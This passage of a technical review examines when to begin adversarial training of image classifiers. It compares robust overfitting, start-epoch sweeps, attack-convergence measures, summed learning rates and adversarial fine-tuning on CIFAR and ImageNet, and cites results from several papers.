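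Most of the reported gains in robust accuracy are therefore too small to rely on, including the 1.04 points in *TAET*, the 0.3 points at best in the *Ignition Phase* sweep, and probably the 1.2 points on the WideResNet. The gains in clean accuracy are somewhat more convincing. All four *Ignition Phase* comparisons with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 showed gains, ranging from 0.9 to 2.8 points, and both CIFAR-100 networks of Gupta and colleagues gained at least two points. A moderate delay may well add a point or two of clean accuracy, though two CIFAR-10 ResNets lost about a point. The 7.19-point gain in *TAET* is well beyond normal variation, but it comes from one type of data and one special loss.

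The losses from switching too late are also too large to be due to chance. In the *Ignition Phase* sweep, switching at 60% of training lowered clean accuracy by 5.4 points and robust accuracy by 5.1 points. Li and colleagues found that switching at 75% of training lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.9 points, more than ten times the standard deviation of their runs.

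## Starting early: when overfitting follows

One argument for delaying adversarial training is that starting early makes a network overfit to attacked images. In the CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, robust overfitting left robust accuracy 8.2 points below its peak. But the run used adversarial training from the first epoch to the last, so it cannot show whether the harm came from starting early or from continuing too long.

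### Harm from long adversarial training

The same decline appeared on every dataset that Rice and colleagues tried, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes).

| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust test error (%) | Final robust test error (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
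| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |

The size of the decline depends on the perturbation budget. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found severe overfitting at the larger budgets but much less at 2/255.

When Rice and colleagues replaced the sharp learning-rate cuts with smoother declines, the networks still overfitted, and their best checkpoints were worse than with the sharp cuts. Wider networks had lower robust error, but a large gap remained between their best and final checkpoints.

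Early stopping was the most effective simple remedy. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to choose a ResNet-18 checkpoint. Its robust test error was 46.9%, almost as low as the 46.7% of the best checkpoint in the run. Other remedies did worse when training ran to the end. Penalties on large weights gave 53.0% or 55.2%, depending on the type, blanking out part of each image gave 48.8%, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1%. Only extra images combined with early stopping did clearly better, at 40.2%.

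All of these results compare earlier and later checkpoints of runs that started adversarial training at epoch 0. They show that the later epochs did harm, and that a trainer can avoid most of it by keeping an earlier checkpoint, without changing the first 100 epochs. They cannot show whether the first epochs did lasting damage, because the best checkpoint would have that damage too. Detecting it would require a comparison with a run that started adversarial training later.

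In a run of $N$ epochs with start epoch $S$, the adversarial phase lasts $N-S$ epochs, so a later start also shortens this phase, which complicates the comparison. Keeping its length fixed would require more total epochs. A practical compromise is to compare the best checkpoint of each run, which largely removes the late decline from both.

### Early stopping with and without a delay

Gupta and colleagues nearly made this comparison. They repeated their CIFAR-10 runs with a rule that, after the first learning-rate cut, stopped training once the loss on clean test images was within 5% of its average over the previous five epochs. The training times imply that all six runs stopped roughly between epochs 110 and 120 out of 155. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under ten-step PGD.

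| Network | Full run, start at 0 | Full run, delayed | Gain from delay | Stopped early, start at 0 | Stopped early, delayed | Gain from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 40.4 | +3.4 | 40.6 | 41.1 | +0.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 41.0 | 41.1 | +0.1 | 42.3 | 41.6 | −0.7 |
| WideResNet-28x10 | 48.5 | 49.7 | +1.2 | 49.2 | 53.6 | +4.4 |

On the ResNet-18, delaying the start and stopping early each raised robust accuracy by about 3.5 points, and using both added less than a point more. Most of the apparent benefit of the delay therefore came from reducing the late decline, which early stopping does just as well. On the ResNet-50, the delayed run did 0.7 points worse when both runs stopped early, although a difference that small could easily be chance.

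The WideResNet results are quite different. With early stopping, the delay improved robustness by 4.4 points, too large a gain to dismiss as ordinary variation between runs. But the delayed network lost 3.9 points between the early stop and the end of training, while the network without a delay lost only 0.7. Delaying adversarial training clearly did not prevent robust overfitting here.

There is good reason to doubt that the 4.4 points measure the harm from an early start. Rice and colleagues adversarially trained the same WideResNet design from epoch 0 and ended at 48.6% robust accuracy, almost exactly where Gupta and colleagues ended without a delay. Yet their best checkpoint reached 56.8%, about three points more than the delayed network that stopped early. They chose that checkpoint on the test images, which slightly inflates its accuracy, and the two groups' recipes differ in other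 ways. Still, Gupta and colleagues probably stopped their undelayed run well after its peak.

This is quite possible because their stopping rule uses the loss on clean images, and clean accuracy can keep improving while robust accuracy falls. Indeed, early stopping lowered the clean accuracy of both ResNets by two to three points, with and without the delay. A rule based on robust accuracy might have stopped the runs at different epochs and changed the size of the gain, or even turned it into a loss.

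The pattern holds under stronger attacks. With early stopping, delaying adversarial training changed accuracy under 100-step PGD by +0.3 points on the ResNet-18, −0.9 on the ResNet-50 and +3.8 on the WideResNet. These results show that early stopping can replace most of the benefit of a delay on one network, and that a delayed network can still overfit. Whether an early start is harmful in general remains unclear, because the results differ across the three networks and each setting has only one reported run.

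Gupta and colleagues also pointed to the training curves. The delayed WideResNet had higher training loss than the undelayed one but higher robust accuracy on test images, which they interpreted as better generalisation. They argued that the delay kept the network from overfitting to irrelevant adversarial examples in its first epochs. But a network with fewer adversarial epochs would normally fit the attacked training images less closely anyway, so one would expect the same curves if only the length of the adversarial phase mattered.

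### Measuring how well an attack has converged

A different way to study the early epochs is to keep adversarial training throughout but vary the quality of the attack. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced a measure for this, the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. It estimates how much more an attacker could raise the loss by moving the image within the perturbation budget:

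$$c(x^k)=\max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\langle x-x^k,\;\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^k),y)\big\rangle$$

Here $x^0$ is the original image and $x^k$ is the image after $k$ steps of the attack. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers value by value and adding the products. The maximum is easy to compute, because the best move sends each input value to whichever end of its permitted range the gradient favours:

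$$c(x^k)=\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1-\big\langle x^k-x^0,\;\nabla_x L\big\rangle$$

The term $\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradient values, and both gradients are taken at $x^k$. Suppose an image has only three values, the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the budget is 0.03. If the attack has changed the values by (0.03, −0.03, −0.01), then $c=0.03\times0.8-0.020=0.004$. The attack has already moved the first two values as far as the budget allows in the directions that raise the loss. Moving the third from −0.01 to 0.03 would raise the loss by about $0.04\times0.1=0.004$, which equals $c$.

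A value of zero means the attack has converged. Either the gradient is zero or every input value is already at the best end of its range. This is only a local test, so a better adversarial example could exist elsewhere in the permitted range.

Wang and colleagues tested FOSC on an eight-layer image network with ten-step PGD. They sorted attacked CIFAR-10 test images into 20 groups by FOSC, and the groups with lower values had lower accuracy and higher loss. They also trained networks with several attack step sizes. The most robust networks used step sizes of half or a quarter of the budget, and their final training examples had FOSC values closer to zero. The training losses were almost the same for all step sizes, so FOSC distinguished the attacks better than loss did.

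### Weak attacks first, strong attacks later

Wang and colleagues then measured FOSC at epochs 10, 60 and 100 of a 120-epoch run. It was much lower at epoch 10 than later, so PGD converged more easily early in training. They suspected that the network was overfitting to the strong examples PGD produced at that stage.

This does not contradict Gupta and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples generated early in training are weak, because they tested those examples on the finished network rather than on the network as it was when the examples were generated.

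A low FOSC at epoch 10 is also weaker evidence than it seems. By the formula, $c$ is at most $2\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, so it is small whenever the gradient is small. A network that has learned little may well respond weakly to every change in its input, and FOSC would then be low even for a poor attack.

The more direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues used FGSM instead of PGD for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The finished network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. PGD also converged better later in training, with the share of examples that had a FOSC below 0.1 rising from under 30% to over 35%. Both networks were trained adversarially for all 120 epochs, so a shorter adversarial phase cannot explain the difference. This makes the experiment better evidence against strong early attacks than any comparison with a clean phase, though the network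 was small. Because the experiment compares final robustness, some of the gain could still come from a smaller decline at the end of training.

They turned the idea into a schedule that controls how well the attack must converge. At epoch $t$, the attack on each image stops once its FOSC falls to a threshold:

$$c_t=\max\Big(c_{\max}-\frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\;0\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10 they set $c_{\max}=0.5$ and $T'=100$, so the threshold starts at 0.5, falls to 0.25 at epoch 50, and is zero for the last 20 of the 120 epochs. The perturbation budget stays at 8/255 throughout, and an image that reaches the threshold after three steps keeps its three-step perturbation.

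They compared this "dynamic" schedule with ordinary PGD training and with curriculum adversarial training, an earlier method that starts without an attack and gradually adds PGD steps. The last column shows accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss from standard PGD.

| Network and method | Clean accuracy (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | Carlini–Wagner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer network, PGD | 66.3 | 40.0 | 36.3 |
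| Eight-layer network, curriculum | 72.4 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Eight-layer network, dynamic | 72.2 | 42.4 | 37.3 |
| WideResNet, PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| WideResNet, curriculum | 77.4 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
| WideResNet, dynamic | 85.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |

Wang and colleagues suggested that the early stages of training matter more for generalisation and the later stages more for final robustness, but left open how the stages interact. The results for the small network fit this suggestion well. Both methods that started with weak attacks gained about six points of clean accuracy, but only the dynamic schedule, whose attacks converged best late in training, was clearly more robust under PGD.

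On the WideResNet, however, both methods had lower clean accuracy than ordinary PGD training, by 2.3 and 9.9 points. A weak start therefore did not reliably improve generalisation. The PGD row matches the clean and PGD accuracies Mądry and colleagues published for their own network, so implementation differences may also have affected the comparison.

The gain in robustness is also small compared with the gain from early stopping. Rice and colleagues' best checkpoint from ordinary PGD training on a WideResNet reached 57.7% accuracy under a 20-step attack, nine points more than the dynamic schedule. The training recipes and attack settings differ, but the size of the gap suggests that much of the 2.9-point gain might disappear against a baseline with early stopping.

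The theory that accompanies the schedule supports strong attacks more clearly than weak early ones. Under assumptions about the smoothness and curvature of the loss, Wang and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient of the adversarial objective after $T$ updates is at most

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt T}+b\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest FOSC allowed, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network and data. More updates shrink the first term but not the second, so a poorly converged attack limits how close training can get to a solution. A smaller $\delta$ always improves the bound. Nothing in it implies that a well-converged attack is harmful in early epochs, so the case for a weak start rests on the experiments.

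Starting with weak attacks helped less as the perturbation budget fell to 2/255, where robust overfitting is also mildest. This would make sense if strong early attacks contributed to overfitting. Wang and colleagues gave a different explanation, that a good attack is easier to find within a small budget, so the choice of schedule matters less.

### Overfitted network or weakened attack?

Some researchers doubt that the decline is overfitting. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Overfitting or Underfitting?* that the main cause is "perturbation underfitting", in which the training attack becomes too weak for the network. Training can lower the loss on attacked images by changing the network so that the attack no longer works well, and ordinary adversarial training doesn't strengthen the attack in response.

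They defined the weakness of the attack as the gap between the largest possible loss and the loss that the attack achieves:

$$G(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)-L(f_\theta(x+\delta_A),y)$$

where $\delta_A$ is the perturbation that the training attack finds. Since the true maximum is out of reach, they estimated the gap with a stronger attack. They compared FGSM with ten-step PGD, and five-step PGD with twenty-step PGD.

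The results for FGSM are convincing. A ResNet-18's accuracy under twenty-step PGD fell from 44.36% at epoch 20 to 0% at epoch 21, and the gap jumped at the same epoch. Li and colleagues also tested the FGSM perturbations on a separate network trained with PGD. From epoch 21, they did no more damage than random noise. When Li and colleagues let training adjust the attack's starting point and step size to raise the loss, most of the collapse disappeared.

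However, this sudden collapse is catastrophic overfitting, and the slow decline under multi-step PGD may have a different cause. Li and colleagues reported that a network trained with ten-step PGD fell from 47.43% at epoch 30 to 31.71% at epoch 200, but they did not measure the gap for that attack. For five-step PGD, the gap grew throughout training. This suggests some weakening but does not show how much of the decline the weakening explains.

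Rice and colleagues' learning curves show that accuracy against ten-step PGD rose on training images but fell on test images. Overfitting to the training images explains this difference directly. A weakened attack cannot explain it on its own, because both sets of images faced the same attack, and if PGD had only become weaker, accuracy should have risen on both.

Li and colleagues also built a faster training method, APART, which learns to strengthen its perturbations and applies them inside the network as well as to the image. It reached 49.30% accuracy under a twenty-step PGD attack, compared with 47.43% for ten-step PGD training, and took 29 seconds per epoch instead of 133. Without the perturbations inside the network, it reached 46.35%, so keeping the attack on the image from weakening was not enough to beat ordinary PGD training.

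Weak adversarial examples may contribute to robust overfitting. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022), leaving low-loss adversarial examples out of training eliminated the overfitting, while leaving out high-loss ones did not. The paper's explanation is that some examples become too weak as the network becomes more robust, much as Li and colleagues argued. The experiment is also compatible with a different explanation, in which a low loss means that the network already fits the training image very closely and further training on it encourages memorisation.

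Neither explanation gives the first epochs a special role. If the attack weakens, the remedy is a stronger attack later in training. If the network fits its training images too closely, the remedy is to stop sooner or use more images.

### What more training images change

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested the second remedy on a large scale. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce up to 50 million extra images in the CIFAR-10 classes, then trained a WideResNet-28x10 for 400 epochs with TRADES. Each epoch contained 50,000 images regardless of how many they had generated, so the extra images did not lengthen training.

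| Generated images | Best epoch | AutoAttack accuracy at best epoch (%) | AutoAttack accuracy at last epoch (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | +0.01 |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.27 | 64.16 | −0.11 |

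With more images, the best epoch moved steadily towards the end of training and the late decline disappeared. The method and the number of epochs stayed the same, so starting adversarial training early is unlikely to be the main cause of robust overfitting. The result also suggests that the decline came from overfitting rather than a weakened attack, since there is no obvious reason why extra images alone would keep an attack strong.

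In runs without generated images, doubling the length of training from 400 to 800 epochs moved the peak only from epoch 86 to epoch 88. The number of passes over the original images therefore seems to matter more than the share of training completed. By the end of a 400-epoch run, robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images.

Repetition alone does not explain overfitting, because fresh images seem to prevent it even when the network keeps seeing the old ones. Wang and colleagues had 20 million generated images and trained on 40,000 of them, along with 10,000 original images, in each epoch. Over 400 epochs, a generated image appears 0.8 times on average and an original one 80 times. Over 2,400 epochs, those averages rise to 4.8 and 480. The original images then appear more often than in a 400-epoch run without generated data, yet robust accuracy does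 not fall.

Short training then becomes the greater risk. With 20 million generated images and a larger batch size, final accuracy under AutoAttack rose with the length of training:

| Epochs | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack accuracy (%) | 63.84 | 65.63 | 66.60 | 67.10 | 67.17 | 67.30 |

Robust accuracy in the 400-epoch run was 3.5 points lower than in the longest run, and Wang and colleagues described this as robust underfitting. Over five repeated runs in a similar setting, the standard deviation was only 0.12 points, so the shortfall is well beyond chance. Most of the improvement came before epoch 1,600.

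With this much data, overfitting is little reason to delay adversarial training. A delay would still save computation, but in a short run it would also remove adversarial epochs that the network could benefit from. Wang and colleagues did not vary the start epoch, so their results don't rule out other benefits from a brief clean phase.

### Recent comparisons of start epochs

Two 2025 papers address the start epoch more directly. In the *Ignition Phase* sweep, Wang and colleagues found almost the same robust accuracy with no clean epochs as with 10 to 30. This suggests that starting early did not cause serious overfitting, although the sweep had no early stopping and its networks were not very robust.

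The clean phase in *TAET* was partly meant to reduce robust overfitting on long-tailed data. Wang and colleagues observed that the robustness of AT-BSL, an earlier method for such data, peaked around epoch 25 of 100 and declined most clearly after epoch 75. They suspected that low clean accuracy was also limiting robustness, and that training on clean data first would help with both problems.

The 1.04-point gain in balanced robustness was measured at the last epoch, without early stopping, so it could come from the shorter adversarial phase. Choosing each run's best checkpoint by its balanced robustness on held-out images would show how much of the gain remains.

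## Starting late: when underfitting follows

Starting adversarial training late risks underfitting, because the remaining updates may be too few or too small to replace the fragile features that the network learned from clean images. The network is then less robust than it could have been, and often less accurate on clean images too.

*Feature Purification* (2020), a theoretical analysis of two-layer networks, argues that clean training mixes small amounts of many features into each unit of the network. Attacks exploit these "dense mixtures", and adversarial training removes them. A network trained adversarially from random weights should avoid learning the mixtures, so starting late adds the work of removing them. This extra work seems manageable when enough training remains, because the paper also reports that, in practice, adversarial training does no worse from clean-trained weights than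 from random ones.

### Signs of underfitting

Training curves can show signs of underfitting, though each sign can mislead on its own. Robust accuracy normally rises steeply just after the switch in any delayed run, so a rise suggests underfitting only if it lasts until training ends. The curve may also flatten only because the learning rate has become tiny. To check for underfitting in that case, a trainer can raise the learning rate and continue adversarial training from the final weights for a few epochs. If robust accuracy on held-out images climbs well above its old level, the original run stopped too soon.

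In an underfitted run, the loss on attacked training images also stays high because training ends before it has fallen far. In Gupta and colleagues' WideResNet run, the training loss rose almost vertically at the switch and then fell gradually. Their delayed network finished with a higher loss than the undelayed one but was still more robust on test images, so a high loss suggests underfitting only when robust test accuracy is also low.

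The most surprising sign is low clean accuracy, which can end up below that of a network trained adversarially from the start, despite the extra clean epochs. When Li and colleagues used TE, the variant of PGD training that avoids robust overfitting, switching to it at epoch 150 of 200 lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points. Adversarial updates probably damage the fragile features quickly, while sturdier replacements take longer to learn, so a run that ends too soon has lost the old features without gaining all of the new ones.

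This sign should disappear if the start is late enough, so high clean accuracy with poor robust accuracy can also mean underfitting. A network with no adversarial updates keeps its full clean accuracy, about 95% on CIFAR-10, but has almost no robustness. Clean accuracy should therefore fall and then recover as the switch moves towards the end of training. The results for TE may show the beginning of this recovery, since switching at epoch 160 gave one point more clean accuracy than switching at 150, about twice the standard deviation of the difference.

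A late start is not the only cause, as short runs on millions of generated images underfitted even with adversarial training throughout.

### Adding up the learning rates that remain

A model with a single weight shows how much remaining training is enough. Suppose that the weight $w$ belongs to a fragile feature, and that the adversarial loss pulls it towards zero with a gradient proportional to its size, $g=aw$. Each update then multiplies the weight by $1-\eta a$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the switch comes at epoch $S$, the fraction of the weight left at the end of training is approximately

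$$\frac{w_{\text{end}}}{w_S}\approx\exp\Big(-A\sum_{t\ge S}\eta(t)\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the remaining epochs and $A$ is $a$ times the number of updates per epoch. The number of epochs left and the learning rate matter only through this sum.

With $A=10$, chosen for illustration, a remaining sum of 0.45 leaves 1% of the fragile weight, 0.15 leaves 22%, and 0.05 leaves 61%. A trainer can therefore give up most of the sum with little effect, but giving up slightly more leaves much of the fragile weight in place. A real network has millions of interacting weights and no single $A$, but the model suggests comparing schedules by their remaining sum.

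The comparison helps to explain why Gupta and colleagues advise against any switch after the first cut in the learning rate, while Li and colleagues recommend one. Both groups start at a learning rate of 0.1, divide it by ten at each cut and use batches of 128 images. Both also make cuts at epochs 100 and 150, but the WideResNet schedule of Gupta and colleagues has an extra one at epoch 105. For a switch at epoch 110, the remaining sums are:

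- WideResNet schedule, 155 epochs: 40 × 0.001 + 5 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.04
- Li and colleagues' schedule, 200 epochs: 40 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.001 = 0.45

With the same start epoch, the second schedule leaves eleven times as much, mostly because it has no cut at epoch 105. The switch would have to come at epoch 160 to leave only 0.04 in that schedule, and accuracy was also poor there. The next table gives the sums for every start epoch that Li and colleagues tested with TE.

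| Start epoch | Summed learning rate left | Share of total | Change in AutoAttack accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.55 | 100% | – |
| 90 | 1.55 | 15% | −1.1 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 5% | −1.5 |
| 110 | 0.45 | 4% | −1.4 |
| 140 | 0.15 | 1.4% | −3.3 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 0.5% | −6.9 |
| 160 | 0.04 | 0.4% | −7.3 |

Neither paper makes this calculation, and the explanation based on it is a hypothesis. But it fits a result that the number of adversarial epochs alone cannot explain. Moving the switch from epoch 140 to 150 lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.6 points, while moving it from 150 to 160 lowered it by only 0.4. Both moves remove ten adversarial epochs, but the first reduces the sum by 0.10 and the second by only 0.01.

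The number of adversarial epochs is a poor guide for another reason. Gupta and colleagues' delayed WideResNet with early stopping was the most robust network in their paper, yet its training time suggests it had only about 30 adversarial epochs. About 15 of those came before the first learning-rate cut, so the summed learning rate after the switch to adversarial training was about 1.6.

The two groups also used different networks, forms of adversarial training and penalties on large weights, any of which could contribute to the conflict. A direct test would train the same WideResNet twice, switching at epoch 110 both times and moving only the second cut, from epoch 105 to 150. The later cut would raise the remaining sum from 0.04 to 0.41. If the network still did badly, the hypothesis would be wrong.

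Li and colleagues also compared the finished networks' neural tangent kernels, computed from 500 images. Networks that had switched between epochs 90 and 110 ended with kernels close to that of the undelayed network, while the network that had switched at epoch 160 ended further away. This suggests that a very late start leads to different features. However, in a separate experiment, networks whose initial weights came from different random distributions also ended with different kernels but had similar accuracy, so a distant kernel is weak evidence of worse features.

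### Limits of the calculation

The share of the total learning rate, summed over training, that remains after a late start depends on the set-up. In the *Ignition Phase* sweep, Wang and colleagues used a cosine schedule over 100 epochs. With that schedule, starting adversarial training after a fraction $s$ of the epochs leaves $1-s-\sin(\pi s)/\pi$ of the total.

| Clean epochs out of 100 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
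|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of summed learning rate left | 61% | 44% | 30% | 18% | 10% |
| Change in robust accuracy (points) | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −3.3 | −5.1 |

In the *Ignition Phase* sweep, robustness starts to fall when 30% of the summed learning rate is left, and it is 3.3 points lower when 18% is left. The TE network of Li and colleagues had 4% left at epoch 110 and lost 1.4 points. The WideResNet of Gupta and colleagues had about 16% left and lost nothing. A rule of keeping at least a quarter would have been too strict for the TE network and the WideResNet, and slightly too lenient for the *Ignition Phase* sweep.

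The sums are not comparable either, because Wang and colleagues used Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Unlike SGD, Adam divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so a weight with a steady gradient moves by about the learning rate at every update, however small the gradient is.

With Adam, the summed learning rate is also a poor guide to whether the weights can move far enough. After a start at epoch 60, the learning rates of the remaining epochs sum to about 0.005 and each epoch has about 391 updates, so a weight could in principle move by 1.9. Weights in such networks usually start at a few hundredths, so this limit cannot be what held these networks back. The useful movement is much smaller than the limit because most updates partly cancel one another.

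Even the undelayed network in this sweep was not very robust, which may matter more. If it was still learning slowly after 100 epochs, any long delay would greatly reduce robustness. The calculation is most useful for comparing start epochs within one recipe, or between similar recipes with the same optimizer.

### Fine-tuning a fully trained network

If a late switch fails because the learning rate is too low, raising the rate again should help. Gupta and colleagues concluded that a trainer cannot simply switch a fully converged clean network to adversarial examples. In the same year, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, did start from fully trained clean networks, using a new learning-rate schedule and only ten epochs of adversarial training.

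For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained a WideResNet-28x10 on clean images for 200 epochs with SGD. The learning rate began at 0.1 and fell to a fifth of its value at epochs 60, 120 and 160. They then changed to Adam and trained on PGD examples. A workshop version of the paper by Jeddi and colleagues gives the learning rate in each adversarial epoch $e$:

$$\eta(e)=\begin{cases}0.0001\,e & \text{for } 1\le e\le 5\\[2pt] 0.0005/2^{\,e-5} & \text{for } 6\le e\le 10\end{cases}$$

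The learning rate climbs to 0.0005 in epoch 5, then halves every epoch and ends near 0.000016. The slow start should let the network adapt to adversarial examples without losing what it learned from clean ones, and the fast decay should leave it little time to overfit.

The ImageNet model was fine-tuned from a publicly available ResNet-50. The table compares the results with those of adversarial training from the start. The attack is 20-step PGD at 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and PGD at 2/255 for ImageNet.

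| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from the start | 87.3 | 45.8 | 5,418 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 88.2 | 51.7 | 486 minutes |
| CIFAR-100, from the start | 62.0 | 20.5 | about 5,000 minutes |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | 68.2 | 23.3 | 486 minutes |
| ImageNet, from the start | 68.0 | 45.0 | about 280 hours |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 69.5 | 43.0 | 32 hours |

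Clean accuracy was higher on all three datasets. Robust accuracy was higher on the two CIFAR datasets but two points lower on ImageNet, although Jeddi and colleagues claim in their abstract that robustness was better on all three. They did not test the networks with AutoAttack.

The time saving depends on whether a clean network already exists. The 486 minutes evidently exclude clean training, which took about 750 minutes for this WideResNet on CIFAR-100. Including it raises the total to about 1,240 minutes, so the saving over adversarial training from the start is fourfold rather than the tenfold shown in the table.

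The CIFAR-10 baseline was also easy to beat. Its accuracies come from Mądry and colleagues, who trained a slightly different network without early stopping. Rice and colleagues' best WideResNet-28x10 checkpoint reached 56.8% under their own PGD attack, five points above the fine-tuned network. Gupta and colleagues' delayed WideResNet with early stopping is closer to the fine-tuned network, with 87.9% clean accuracy and 51.9% under 20-step PGD. On this evidence, ten epochs of fine-tuning do about as well as a well-timed switch with early stopping, and both may fall short of the best adversarial training from the start.

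The fine-tuned networks may have been slightly underfitted. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning against a stronger attack, with a budget of 10/255, raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 23.3% to 25.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. The network could therefore become more robust than ten epochs at the smaller budget had made it. This is only weak evidence of underfitting, because a larger training budget often raises robustness and lowers clean accuracy anyway.

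Better clean-trained networks gave better results after adversarial fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 images to clean training but not to fine-tuning raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 pretrained on about a billion extra images reached 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy after fine-tuning, 5.0 and 7.5 points higher than a ResNet-50 trained without them. Fine-tuning evidently preserved much of what these networks had learned in clean training.

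### Why ten epochs can be enough

The CIFAR networks' learning rate had fallen to 0.1 × 0.2³ = 0.0008 by the end of clean training. Ten more epochs of SGD at that rate would have given a summed learning rate of 0.008, a fifth of what remained in Li and colleagues' schedule after a switch at epoch 160. If the summed rate matters as the hypothesis suggests, continuing the old schedule with adversarial examples would have failed badly.

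The new learning rates produce much larger steps, even though they are numerically smaller, because they are used with Adam. Consider a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001. SGD with a learning rate of 0.0008 and the usual momentum of 0.9, which makes steady movement ten times larger, changes the weight by 0.000008 per update. Adam with a learning rate of 0.0005 changes it by about 0.0005, roughly sixty times as much. The fine-tuned network therefore gets a period of large steps before the small ones, while a network switched at the end of a decayed schedule gets only small steps.

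The two papers would be consistent if the weights of a fully trained clean network are a usable starting point for adversarial training but the learning rate at the end of clean training is not. Gupta and colleagues restarted the optimizer and its learning rate at the switch in their MNIST runs but kept the old schedule on CIFAR.

Once the steps are large enough, longer training can do harm. Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one clean-trained ResNet-18 with six schedules, which halved the learning rate every 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 epochs. Longer intervals raised robust accuracy on the training images but lowered both clean and robust accuracy on test images. Halving every epoch did best, even though its learning rates add up to the equivalent of only two epochs at the initial rate. The experiment supports the fast decay, but the paper doesn't test the slow start in the same way,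 and the slow start could matter much less than the decay.

Learning rates do not explain everything, however. The learning rates over the ten fine-tuning epochs sum to 0.0020, less than half the total that remained after 60 clean epochs in the *Ignition Phase* sweep. Both runs used Adam with similar peak rates (0.0005 and 0.00035), yet the fine-tuned WideResNet did well and the network in the sweep lost five points. The WideResNet was much wider, better suited to small images, and had completed its clean training, so the network and the quality of its clean features probably also matter. Fine-tuning the same clean network for ten epochs with the same optimizer, once with the old learning rate and once with a restored one, would separate these explanations.

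### Later support

Later work has more often adopted the idea than repeated the ten-epoch experiment. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) started adversarial training from a fully trained clean network because runs from random weights on ImageNet can fail completely. This improved clean and robust accuracy across several network designs. The paper attributes the improvement to the low initial clean loss, which helps early in adversarial training. It found no further benefit from pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the dataset, so more pretraining data may not always help as much as it did for Jeddi and colleagues.

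*Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2023) adds a constraint that keeps the network's internal representations close to those of the clean-trained network. Fine-tuning with this constraint took a ResNet-18 from 94.5% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under 30-step PGD to 85.1% and 49.6%. A larger WideResNet reached 88.5% and 52.3%. The paper's main tests used AutoAttack, and the method's variants ranked in the same order under the other attacks. These results show that a network can become robust after clean training has finished, though the constraint may account for some of the clean accuracy.

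In all of these experiments, the network had already learned the task on clean images. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* found that when the task is also new to the network, adversarial training from the first fine-tuning step can prevent it from learning the task properly.

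## Why clean training beforehand can help

A network trained only on clean data has almost no robustness. Yet adversarial training that starts from its weights can produce about as much robustness as adversarial training from random weights, and sometimes better clean accuracy. In most proposed explanations, clean training accomplishes part of what adversarial training would otherwise have to, but the explanations differ on which part.

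### Feature purification

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, in a simplified setting, clean training finds nearly the right weights, and adversarial training only has to remove a small fragile part from each hidden unit. Every input in this setting has the form

$$x=Mz+\xi$$

The columns $M_1,\dots,M_d$ of the matrix $M$ are $d$ orthogonal features, $z$ lists how strongly each feature appears, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are nonzero, with $k$ smaller than $\sqrt d$, so each image contains few features. The label is the sign of $\sum_j w^*_j z_j$, where the fixed weights $w^*_j$ all have similar sizes, so every feature that appears contributes to the label.

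The network has one hidden layer, whose units respond only to signals above a threshold. Ignoring constant factors, many of these units end clean training with weights close to

$$w\approx w^*_jM_j+\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j}w^*_{j'}M_{j'}$$

The first term is a single pure feature. The second is the "dense mixture", a small trace of all the other features.

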